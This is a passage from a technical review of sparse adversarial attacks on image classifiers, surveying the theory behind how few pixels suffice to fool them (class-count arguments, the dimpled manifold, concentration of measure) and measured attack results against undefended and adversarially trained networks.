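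The search may adjust the same ten pixels thousands of times without raising the L0 distance above ten, because L0 counts each changed pixel once. The network's output depends only on the final input. In L2, however, the adjustments accumulate. For example, a thousand steps of 0.01 to one pixel, all in the same direction, add up to a distance of 10. The argument therefore doesn't apply to dense changes. Shamir and colleagues leave open whether some other argument could work for L2.

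The search can fail if the matrix has no inverse. Shamir and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, because a random matrix of real numbers is invertible with probability one. But the matrix in a network is a product of several layers' matrices. In a plain layered network, this product has no inverse if any layer has fewer than m active units, whatever the weights are. That is improbable in a wide layer but quite possible in a narrow one.

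The search can also get stuck at a boundary between two linear pieces. When the input crosses the boundary, a unit switches and the matrix changes, and the next step, computed from the new matrix, may move the input straight back. One extra pixel avoids this. With m + 1 adjustable values and only m scores, the values can move in at least one direction without changing any score. The attacker can move far enough in that direction to clear the boundary while the scores stay on their path. This raises the predicted number of pixels from m to m + 1, or eleven for MNIST.

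A third kind of failure, which is harder to exclude, is that the search may take infinitely many ever-shorter steps and converge partway along the path. Shamir and colleagues use the extra pixel to randomize the direction of each step, which gives the search a chance of getting past such points, but they have no proof that it will. For real networks, m + 1 is therefore a conjecture, though there is a good argument for it.

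### The experiment on MNIST

To test the prediction, Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which reached 95.72% accuracy on MNIST. They chose the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most across the training images and ran the randomized search 1,000 times, abandoning any run that strayed from the path or passed 2,000 steps. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into every other digit, using the same 11 pixels with different values each time. When the target was a 3, all ten scores matched those of the target image to two decimal places. With only 10 pixels, the algorithm found no adversarial examples.

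The failure with 10 pixels fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that 11 are necessary, because without the extra pixel the search is deterministic and stops at the first obstacle. Deng and colleagues showed that six pixels or fewer are enough to make a classifier mislabel many MNIST images when any wrong label counts as success.

Matching all ten scores is also much more than an attacker needs. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and pixel values are unbounded. Raising a single pixel far enough then makes it predict whichever class has the largest weight on that pixel. With 784 pixels and ten classes, each class probably has the largest weight on dozens of pixels, so changing one pixel would be enough to reach any target class. Similar reasoning applies to a ReLU network, which also behaves linearly once a single pixel is extreme enough, though some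 classes might have no suitable pixel. So if values are unbounded, m + 1 is the number of changes needed to copy another image's scores exactly, and changing the label may take far fewer.

Real pixel values are bounded, which raises the number of pixels an attack must change. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their search may produce values outside the range from black to white, since it has no step to prevent this. When Modas and colleagues enforced this range, the simpler version of SparseFool lost most of its success. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could stay within the range by changing more pixels by smaller amounts, but they don't work out how many more.

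In theory, any m + 1 pixels will work, but in practice the choice matters a great deal, as the control with randomly placed pixels on ImageNet showed. Some untargeted attacks on MNIST change 11 to 13 pixels, close to the predicted 11, but this match is probably a coincidence because those attacks keep pixel values in range, accept any wrong label and choose their pixels carefully.

### The prediction for a thousand classes

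ImageNet is a better test because it has 1,000 classes. The theory predicts that changing about 1,001 channel values, or 0.7% of those in a picture of the usual size, is enough to reach any chosen class.

In a targeted test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Croce and colleagues allowed changes to 150 pixels, or at most 450 channel values. Their random search, with up to 100,000 queries, found targeted examples within this limit. Several rival methods almost never succeeded, including the gradient-based JSMA-CE, which reached the target class on only 0.4% of pictures for the VGG network and 1.4% for the ResNet. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (2020) reports that its attack, VFGA, changes fewer values than the random search when both succeed. So for at least some pictures, less than half the predicted number is enough, even with pixel values kept in range.

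Other targeted attacks change more than 1,001 values. The attack in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) reached the target class every time on ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, changing an average of about 1% of the values, or roughly 2,700. But it caps the change to each value at around 0.05, so it has to change more values than an attack with no cap would. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same attack changed 5.4% of the values, about 166, while the theory predicts 11. The count was 16 times as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes and the pictures have 87 times as many values.

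The theory gives a number of changes that should be enough, not a minimum, and it allows changes of any size. Counts below the prediction therefore don't refute it, and neither do counts from attacks that cap the size of each change. But neither result supports the idea that the number of classes determines how many values an attacker typically has to change. Untargeted attacks don't settle the question, because the attacker has to beat only one rival class, and *GreedyFool* (2020) reports a median of 27 pixels for them on ImageNet. A direct test would train the same network on the same pictures with the classes merged into 10, 100 or 1,000 groups, then check whether the number of values a targeted attack has to change rises with the number of groups.

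### Whether adversarial training can help

The argument doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. Shamir and colleagues therefore conjecture that targeted sparse attacks will work against any network that remains piecewise linear and keeps the same number of classes, including an adversarially trained one. In their list of open problems, they make a stronger claim and present it as a result of their analysis: adversarial training "should have no effect" on whether adversarial examples exist.

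This explanation is plausible if pixel values are unbounded. It doesn't follow for real images, whose pixel values are bounded, because training can make the scores less responsive to each pixel. The 11 pixels might then have to be brighter than white or darker than black, in which case an attacker limited to valid values would need to change more of them. Adversarial examples could still exist, but the number of pixels changed matters more than their existence, since anyone can turn a 7 into a 3 by redrawing the whole picture.

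Some indirect evidence suggests that training can raise this number. The adversarially trained transformer that Cinà and colleagues attacked had a higher median than their undefended ResNet-18, although the two networks differ in other ways and the attacks were untargeted. A later section covers networks trained on sparse attacks, which are a more direct test.

Median filters are also a problem for the conjecture. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This operation is continuous and piecewise linear, like the max-pooling that the argument allows, although Shamir and colleagues suggest that median filters might work as a defence because they are usually discontinuous. The filter can still weaken a sparse attack, because a single extreme pixel cannot push the middle value past the values of its neighbours. If the attacker's pixels are far apart, their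 effect on the scores is limited however extreme they become. A piecewise linear network can therefore resist changes to some sets of m + 1 pixels, so the attacker's choice of pixels matters.

### The dimpled manifold

Two years later, Adi Shamir and two new co-authors offered a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). They start from the observation that natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. These images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. A network has to label images on this surface correctly, but training barely constrains what it does elsewhere.

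The 2021 paper argues that training uses this freedom in two phases. In the first, fast phase, the boundary between two classes moves close to the image manifold almost everywhere. In the second, slower phase, the boundary forms shallow dimples, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step at right angles to the manifold, instead of travelling along it from cats to guacamole. This would explain why the changes are so small and look like noise rather than the target class.

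This account measures distance in L2 and considers two classes at a time, so it doesn't predict how many pixels an attacker must change. It suggests why sparse changes might work, though. If the manifold of natural images has k dimensions in an n-dimensional space, a change to a single value has on average only k/n of its squared length along the manifold. Most of a sparse change therefore points away from natural images, as does most of a random change. The account also differs from the 2019 argument on adversarial training. Training on attacked images deepens the dimples, so the attacker has to go further to cross the boundary.

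Plots of the boundary show the two phases on low-dimensional artificial data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell rapidly over the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated.

They also tested whether adversarial changes point away from the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They made adversarial examples with a standard L2 attack and split each change into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the table, the length ratio is the length of the whole change divided by the length of the part along the manifold. The last column gives that part's share of the total effect on the scores.

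| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Share of all dimensions | Length ratio, adversarial | Length ratio, random | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2.0% | 3.68 | 7 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.2% | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% |

The part along the manifold had very little effect, which the 2021 paper takes as support for its account. But the manifold contains very few of the directions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its share of the effect is almost exactly its share of the dimensions, as it would be in a network equally sensitive in every direction. On MNIST, its share of the effect is four times its share of the dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the adversarial changes pointed away from the manifold more than random changes do.

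The same problem affects a second experiment, which confined the attack to directions along the manifold, meaning those along which one natural image turns into another. The attacker then had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as without the restriction, while an attacker confined to the other directions had to move it only 1% to 3% further. On a linear classifier with no preferred directions, restricting an attacker to equally few random directions would increase the distance by a factor of 4.9 to 7. Without a control that uses random directions, the result doesn't show that the manifold directions are special. It is still striking that, on colour photographs, they have no more influence on the network than the rest.

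Within days of the account's publication, Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, said in a June 2021 video that he disagreed with it and discussed an alternative he called the "Stretchy Feature Model". The video's description, reproduced in Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, links to his replication code.

A more general objection to explanations based on leaving the manifold is that adversarial examples also exist on it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) starts from this point and examines how much such examples contribute to networks' poor performance under attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) conclude that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. The objection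 has limited force against the dimpled manifold model, because the 2021 paper itself produces on-manifold examples and claims only that they lie further away.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a rival explanation based on the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident of a given class, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same measure. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy against dense changes of up to 8/255. If the relationship is causal, training can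 reduce vulnerability by shrinking these regions, even though the network stays piecewise linear and has the same ten classes. They measured robust accuracy only against dense attacks, so it is unknown whether smaller regions also force an attacker to change more pixels.

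## Bounds from high-dimensional geometry: when about the square root of n changes suffice

The argument from the number of classes depends on how a ReLU network computes its scores, but another group of theorems depends only on how the inputs are distributed. For some distributions, every classifier with a small error rate has errors close to almost every input. An attacker can reach one by changing a number of values proportional to √n, where n is the number of values in the input.

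### Ten thousand coin flips

In n = 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is usually close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50. Only about 1% of all sequences have 4,883 heads or fewer. Changing 117 heads to tails moves a typical sequence, with 5,000 heads, into this set, and 233 changes, or 2.3% of the tosses, are enough for 99% of all sequences. This is an example of concentration of measure: when an input has many independent values, any set that is not too small lies within a short distance of almost every input.

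If a classifier mislabels 1% of all 10,000-bit strings, and its errors are the strings with the fewest ones, the attacker needs the same 117 or 233 changes. Placing the errors elsewhere would not make them harder to reach. A theorem from the 1960s established that, among sets of a given size, the hardest to reach is a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within a fixed number of changes of one string. The strings with the fewest ones form such a ball around the string of all zeros.

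Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, used this theorem to bound the robustness of any classifier of uniformly random bit strings, whatever the true labels are. In such strings, the bits are independent and 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the classifier starts with 1% error and n is large, an attacker can raise the error to 50% by changing at most 1.17√n bits per string, and to 99% by changing at most 2.34√n. Their bounds for every n are slightly weaker, at 1.52√n and 3.04√n. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered string, whose true label may differ from the original's.

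### From fair coins to any independent values

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to all product distributions. In a product distribution, each value is independent of the others, but different values may follow different distributions. Let S be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let S_b contain every input within b changes of S. The measure of a set is the probability that a random input falls in it. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand then gives

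measure(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / measure(S).

Suppose the classifier has 1% error, and the attacker wants an error within reach of 99% of inputs. The last term must then be 0.01, so exp(−b²/n) must be 0.0001, and

b = √(n × ln 10,000) ≈ 3.03√n.

The table gives this bound and the bound for reaching half of the inputs, for three input sizes. The measured counts come from attacks on ordinary networks.

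| Dataset | n | Bound, half of inputs | Measured, typical input | Bound, 99% of inputs | Measured, at least 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 64 | 11 to 13 | 85 | no figure |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5 | 168 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 893 | 5 to 24 | 1,177 | at most 150 |

The networks on which the counts were measured have error rates above 1%, which lowers the bound only slightly because it depends on the error rate only through a logarithm. At the CIFAR-10 network's 5.2% error, the bound for 99% of inputs is 152 instead of 168. Greater accuracy therefore also offers little protection. Cutting the error on ImageNet from 1% to 0.01% would raise the bound only from 1,177 to 1,442.

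The inequality also holds when each value is a block of several numbers, so a colour pixel can count as one value even though its three channels depend on each other. The bounds for 99% of inputs are then 97 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 680 on ImageNet.

The measured counts are consistent with the theorem, but concentration can't explain why they are so low. Even if the values in a photograph were independent, the theorem would guarantee errors only within 1,177 changes on ImageNet, about eight times as many as attacks need. The rest of the vulnerability would have to come from the networks, and the theorem doesn't rule out a network that withstands several times as many changes. On MNIST, the bound is 85 pixels, which may be enough to draw a different digit, since a digit's strokes typically cover about 150 pixels.

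Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a more general theorem for any distribution and measure of distance under which large sets expand quickly. Suppose that b changes are enough to expand any set containing at least half of the inputs to cover more than 99% of them. From more than half of all inputs, an attacker with b changes can then reach one of the 1% that are misclassified. Otherwise, at least half of all inputs would be more than b changes from any error. But b changes would expand that half to cover more than 99% of inputs, including some errors, which is a contradiction. Another b changes extend the attacker's reach from half of the inputs to more than 99%.

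### Images spread through a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without independence. They treat an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, where each value runs from 0 to 1, and make two other assumptions. The classifier must assign the class in question to at most half of the cube's volume. The images of that class must also not be too crowded: their density may nowhere exceed U times the density of images spread evenly over the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within b changed pixels of another label, with probability at least

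1 − 2U × exp(−b²/n).

If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and 2.30√n changes are enough for 99% of them, or 893 at ImageNet size. Real images are far more concentrated, and the bound weakens quickly as U grows. If each pixel of a class always stays within one half of its range, so that some pixels are always dark and others always bright, the class occupies a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the cube. U is then at least 2ⁿ, and the bound rises to about 83% of all pixels. If each pixel keeps to less than about 37% (1/e) of its range, the bound exceeds n and is uninformative.

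Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U is infinite if natural images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the images some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. But a little noise may not be enough. For a class with only one image, the noise would have to spread each pixel over more than 37% of its range for the theorem to give a nontrivial bound, though a varied class would need less.

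This theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, unlike the results for product distributions, which need some initial errors. Suppose the true label of an image is whether its average brightness is above or below one half. A classifier that computes the average never makes a mistake, but an attacker can still flip its output on almost any image drawn from a uniform distribution by changing a number of pixels proportional to √n. The true label then changes too, so few people would call the result an adversarial example. In such cases, the theorem limits how far apart two classes can be but doesn't show a fault in the classifier.

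### Whether the bounds for sparse changes are different in kind

The same paper gives bounds for other measures of distance, so the sparse and dense cases can be compared under identical assumptions. The table gives the size of change that suffices for 99% of the images in a class spread evenly over a cube of ImageNet size.

| Measure | Sufficient change | Largest possible change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
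| L0 | 893 | 150,528 | 0.6% |
| L1 | 273 | 150,528 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 0.70 | 388 | 0.2% |
| L-infinity | 0.70 | 1 | 70% |

For L0, L1 and L2, the sufficient change is a small share of the largest possible one, and this share falls as 1/√n as the image grows, so the sparse (L0) bound scales like the L2 bound. The L-infinity bound, by contrast, stays at 70% of the full range whatever the image size, more than twenty times the customary limit of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets expand almost as slowly as this bound allows, so a better proof would not lower it much. For images in a cube, the theorems therefore give almost no information about L-infinity attacks, the most common dense kind.

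A theorem about all classifiers has to hold for the most resistant ones, and these differ between sparse and dense attacks. The classifiers that best resist sparse changes rely evenly on all values, while those that best resist changes limited in L-infinity rely on very few. For example, if a classifier labels images by whether a single pixel is dark or bright, a sparse attacker can always change the label by changing that pixel. A dense attacker who moves every value by up to 8/255 can change the label for only about 6% of evenly distributed images, those in which the pixel is already near the middle of its range. If the classifier uses average brightness instead, a sparse attacker has to alter about 289 values to change the label for 99% of images, but a dense attacker can do so by moving each value by only 0.5/255.

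A result similar to the one for coin flips holds for L2 distance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that when each value follows a bell curve, the sets that expand most slowly are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. With a standard deviation of 1 per value, a half-space containing 1% of the inputs is within 2.33 of half of them and within 4.65 of 99%. These distances don't depend on n, while the typical length of an input grows as √n. The set of bit strings with the fewest ones also lies on one side of a flat boundary, that of a linear classifier with equal weights.

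The L0 inequality for product distributions is still more general in one respect, because it ignores the size of each change. The values can be anything, including bits and categories with no natural order, whereas the L2 results need particular distributions, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over the cube. Rescaling or recoding individual values can change an L2 distance but not the L0 count.

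### From existence to a working attack

These theorems prove that errors lie nearby, but they give no efficient way to find them. For product distributions, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that finds them in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A defender therefore cannot rely on the search taking too long for these distributions. The attacker must be able to query the classifier, look up true labels and draw random inputs from the distribution.

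The attack goes through the input one value at a time. At each one, it estimates the chance that the classifier would be wrong if all the later values were random. If some choice for the current value would raise this chance by a set amount, about 1/√n, the attack makes that change. Otherwise, it keeps the original value, unless that would lower the chance. In that case, it picks a replacement that does not lower it. By the last value, the chance has usually reached 1, and the input is misclassified.

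The average number of changes is at most

(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2/(1 − ρ))),

where μ is the initial error and ρ the error the attacker wants to reach. To go from 1% to 99%, this is about 460√n, which is more than n for all three image sizes in the first table. The guarantee only becomes useful for inputs with more than about 212,000 values. The attack itself may do better than its guarantee, but nothing is proved for these sizes beyond what an attacker could do by changing everything.

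Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) removed most of this excess in *Computational Concentration of Measure* by measuring progress in ratios. Their attack changes a value when doing so multiplies the chance of an error by a set factor. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% then counts as much as a rise from 30% to 60%, so the attack no longer skips small increases early on.

The number of changes follows from a short calculation. The chance starts at 0.01 and ends at 1, so its logarithm rises by ln 100, or about 4.6. Each change raises the logarithm by at least some amount λ, and the random variation in the values lowers it by at most λ²/2 per value on average. If the attack makes N changes on average, then

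λN − nλ²/2 ≤ ln 100.

The best choice of λ gives N ≤ √(2n × ln 100), which is again 3.03√n. The averages for the three image sizes are therefore at most 85, 168 and 1,177, the same as the bounds for reaching 99% of inputs.

That calculation assumes the attacker knows each chance exactly. A real attacker has to estimate it from random samples, which is impractical when the chance is tiny, so the practical attack stops if the chance falls too low. Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens and that the practical attack matches the existence bound up to a constant factor. They also prove that an attacker who fixes all the queries in advance may need exponentially many. For example, if the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, most random changes cancel out, and an attacker who only samples inputs near the original will almost never cross the boundary.

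### Why real images may escape the bounds

Natural images do not come from a product distribution, in which each pixel would be drawn independently, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices, and Etesami and colleagues say that theirs don't rule out robust classifiers for such data.

The independence assumption makes a large difference on MNIST. If the 784 pixels were independent, the number of inked pixels would have a standard deviation of at most 14. Real digits vary much more, and a thin 1 and a thick 0 can differ by well over a hundred inked pixels. If a classifier misclassified only the 1% of digits with the most ink, many thin digits would probably be more than 85 pixel changes from an error, whereas the inequality, which assumes independence, would put 99% of inputs within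 that distance.

Shafahi and colleagues isolate the role of image size with "big MNIST", which replaces each original pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b. The image's L2 norm grows by the same factor, so larger images are no more vulnerable in relative terms. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became more vulnerable as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks matched the theorem: the change needed to fool them doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and again to 112 × 112. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks must therefore have come from their training.

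For sparse changes, enlarging the image can help the defender even more. A classifier can first take the most common value in each block, which forces the attacker to change at least half of a block to alter one original pixel. If the attacker had to change seven pixels of the original digit, a version with 4 × 4 blocks would require at least 56 changes. The count then grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Neighbouring pixels in enlarged photographs also repeat much of the same information, though they are not exact copies, and a classifier could use this repetition in a similar way.

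Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST with CIFAR-10. Images in the two datasets have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable to L2 attacks, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U. This explanation fits the theorem, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as how hard their classes are to tell apart.

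### Measuring concentration on real data

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated concentration directly for two real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They looked for the region that expands least when an attacker may move each input by a fixed distance, among all regions that contain at least a given share of the data, say 1%. The size of the expanded region gives the lowest error under attack that concentration allows for a classifier with 1% error. One minus that error is the dataset's intrinsic robustness.

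They found that in most settings this limit was far better than what the best adversarially trained networks achieved. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), a later group got more accurate estimates by searching among half-spaces, which strengthened the conclusion. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) describes the earlier work as showing that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that other factors may account for the gap.

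These measurements are evidence against the claim that geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable, but they don't show that anyone can build a robust classifier. The search for a slowly expanding region ignores the labels, so it may find a region where no real classifier would make its errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* similarly argues that the labels are essential for working out the real limits. The measurements also use L2 and L-infinity distances, so we can't tell from the measured gap how many changed pixels the best possible classifier could withstand.

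Another line of work applies concentration to the network's weights, so it needs no assumptions about images and the objection about natural images doesn't apply. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, at any constant depth and any width. The proof uses concentration on the group of high-dimensional rotations, which Mahloujifar and colleagues list among the spaces suitable for such arguments. However, the theorem covers only random networks, and training changes the weights.

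### Truncation in a Gaussian mixture

A classifier can sometimes withstand a sparse attacker even when its inputs have independent values. In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) study two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around different centres. They find budgets below which a sparse attacker has almost no effect on a classifier that uses truncation.

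Values drawn from a bell-shaped distribution have no upper limit, so an attacker can overturn an ordinary linear score by making a single value enormous. A truncated score leaves the k largest and k smallest terms out of the sum, where k is the number of values the attacker can change, so it excludes any enormous value. The attacker can still change which ordinary values are counted, but each change has a limited effect.

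Suppose an input has 150,528 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is slightly above zero in one class and equally far below it in the other, with the distance chosen so that a plain sum misclassifies 1% of inputs. An attacker who changes 24 values can raise the error of the truncated sum to only about 3%. Raising it to 50% takes about 142 changes.

No other classifier could withstand many more changes. For any single value, the two bell curves overlap almost completely, so an attacker can turn both into the same intermediate distribution by giving each value only a 0.24% chance of being replaced. That comes to about 360 changes per input, or 0.93√n, after which the two classes are statistically identical and every classifier can only guess. The real limit in this model is therefore close to √n, since truncation withstands budgets well below √n and no classifier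 withstands budgets well above it.

An ordinary network mislabels half of ImageNet photographs after 24 or fewer changes to the input, far fewer than it takes to make the truncated sum fail. The comparison is loose, because the two classes in the model differ slightly in every value, so a classifier can discard a few hundred values and still tell the classes apart. In a photograph, the values that distinguish one breed of dog from another may be few and close together, and truncation could remove them along with the attacker's changes.

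## Networks trained against dense noise, attacked through a few pixels

Truncation works because the classifier's designer expects an attacker who changes only a few values. Most adversarial training instead prepares a network for an attacker who changes every value slightly. Sparse attacks on these networks show how far their robustness extends beyond the kind of change used in training.

### An early result on MNIST

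In 2018, Schott and colleagues reported that sparse changes easily fooled the leading defence of the time, an MNIST network trained against L-infinity noise. Tramèr and Boneh measured a similar weakness in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it classified about 91% of digits correctly under that attack. When they allowed changes with an L1 size of up to 10, enough to turn ten black pixels white, accuracy fell to about 12%, the same as for a network with no adversarial training.

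The first layer of the trained network learned filters that output zero until a pixel is brighter than about 0.3, the limit on noise during training, and then pass on only the excess. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and noise within the limit can't lift them over this threshold, so the first layer removes it. The defence depends entirely on that limit, because an attacker who can turn a black pixel white exceeds the threshold by about 0.7.

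The thresholds also keep many attacks from finding this weakness. Below a threshold the slope is zero, so an attack can't tell from the gradient that a larger change would affect the output. This problem is known as gradient masking. The network had high accuracy against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but it failed against attacks that use only its predicted labels.

More recent attacks confirm the early result. Cinà and colleagues needed a median of nine pixels to fool an MNIST network trained against L-infinity perturbations, and a random search that changed at most 24 pixels fooled it on 99.9% of digits. Other studies needed 11 to 13 pixels to fool undefended MNIST networks, but they used weaker attacks, so the lower count for the trained network doesn't mean that training made it more fragile.

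### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10

Thresholds suit images that are almost entirely black and white, so photographs are a fairer test. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing up to 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels. They ran two versions of their own gradient-based attack, then Croce and colleagues' random search, each for up to 10,000 iterations. They counted an image as robust only if all three attacks failed.

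The gradient-based attack Sparse-PGD keeps a proposed colour and a score for every pixel. It recolours the 20 pixels with the highest scores, then uses the gradient to update the colours and scores. If it chooses the same pixels for three steps without success, it draws new random scores. One version updates the colours of only the chosen pixels, and the other updates them all.

The table gives robust accuracy on the whole test set for three pixel budgets. Where there are several networks, it gives the range.

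| Training | Networks | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD | 2 per budget | 80.9–90.3% | 57.4–71.6% | 37.6–63.7% | 36.2–61.7% |

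Training against L-infinity noise gives some protection against few-pixel attacks, but an attacker can overcome it by changing a few more pixels. When ten pixels are changed, the L-infinity-trained networks still classify about a quarter of the images correctly, compared with one in 200 for the undefended network. At 20 pixels, almost no protection remains. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under a ten-pixel attack was 6.1% to 11.6% for the L-infinity-trained networks, about 18% for the L1-trained ones and 0.1% for the undefended one.

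The L1-trained networks have the best robust accuracy of the networks with no sparse training, despite the lowest clean accuracy. Under a 20-pixel attack, they still correctly classify about 21% of the images they originally got right, compared with 6% to 8% for the L-infinity-trained networks.

### Dense and sparse robustness of the same networks

Zhong and Liu don't list how well these networks resist the attacks they were trained for. Cinà and colleagues report this for several of the CIFAR-10 networks, in a study where attack budgets count channel values instead of pixels. The last two columns of the table use the most successful of four attacks. The random search was given 10,000 queries, and the other attacks 5,000 steps each. The clean accuracy of the two L1-trained networks is an estimate based on the weakest attacks, which succeed only on images the network already gets wrong.

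| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, own dense attack | Median values changed | Robust accuracy, 24 values | Robust accuracy, 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | – | 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 89.7% | 59.5% | 11 | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity | 93.7% | 63.9% | 11 | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity | 85.7% | 52.5% | 13 | 22.3% | 4.1% |
| L2 | 91.1% | 72.9% | 15 | 21.9% | 1.6% |
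| L1 | 87.1% | not listed | 32 | 59.0% | 24.0% |
| L1 | 76.2% | not listed | 20 | 42.7% | 13.9% |

Training against L-infinity noise gives some protection against sparse changes, roughly doubling the number of values an attacker has to change. L1 training raises that number four- to sixfold. But the first L-infinity-trained network withstands L-infinity attacks on 59.5% of images and a change to 50 of 3,072 values on only 3.2%. Of the three networks, the one most robust to dense changes is also the least robust to sparse ones, so in this small group, a good score on the usual benchmark doesn't predict resistance to sparse changes.

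The gap between the two L1-trained networks arises partly because misclassified images are counted as needing zero changes, and the less accurate network gets about 24% of clean images wrong. Among correctly classified images, the median number of changed values needed to cause an error is between 24 and 50 for that network and between 32 and 50 for the other. With 100 changed values, 3.3% of the input, even the better of the two networks still classifies only 1% of images correctly.

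On ImageNet, the adversarially trained transformer mentioned earlier has a listed accuracy of 41.8% under L-infinity attack. When the attacker can change 150 channel values, or 0.1% of the picture, the transformer still classifies 12% of the 1,000 test pictures correctly, while the undefended ResNet-18 gets none right.

### Why so little resistance carries over

This is partly because the sets of changes allowed to the two attackers barely overlap. A sparse attacker can move a channel value about 32 times as far as a training limit of 8/255 allows. Twenty pixels contain 60 channel values, and if each of these moves by 0.5, the change has an L2 size of 3.9. A change within the training limit has an L2 size of at most 1.74, even if it alters all 3,072 values. An attacker with 20 pixels can therefore produce images much further from the original than any the network saw in training.

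Tramèr and Boneh show that there can also be a deeper conflict, because resisting the two attacks may require different features. They use a simple statistical model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, with two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals the class with probability p, and the opposite class otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is η in class +1 and −η in class −1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

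For example, let d be 3,072, α be 3 and p be 95%, so that η is about 0.054. A classifier that reads only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An L-infinity attacker limited to 2η, or 0.108, cannot change that feature's sign, but a sparse attacker can, which reverses the classifier's answer. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. In class +1 the sum averages 166, so a sparse attacker who changes one feature by 2 barely affects it. The L-infinity attacker can lower every weak feature by 0.108, which moves the average to −166 and makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

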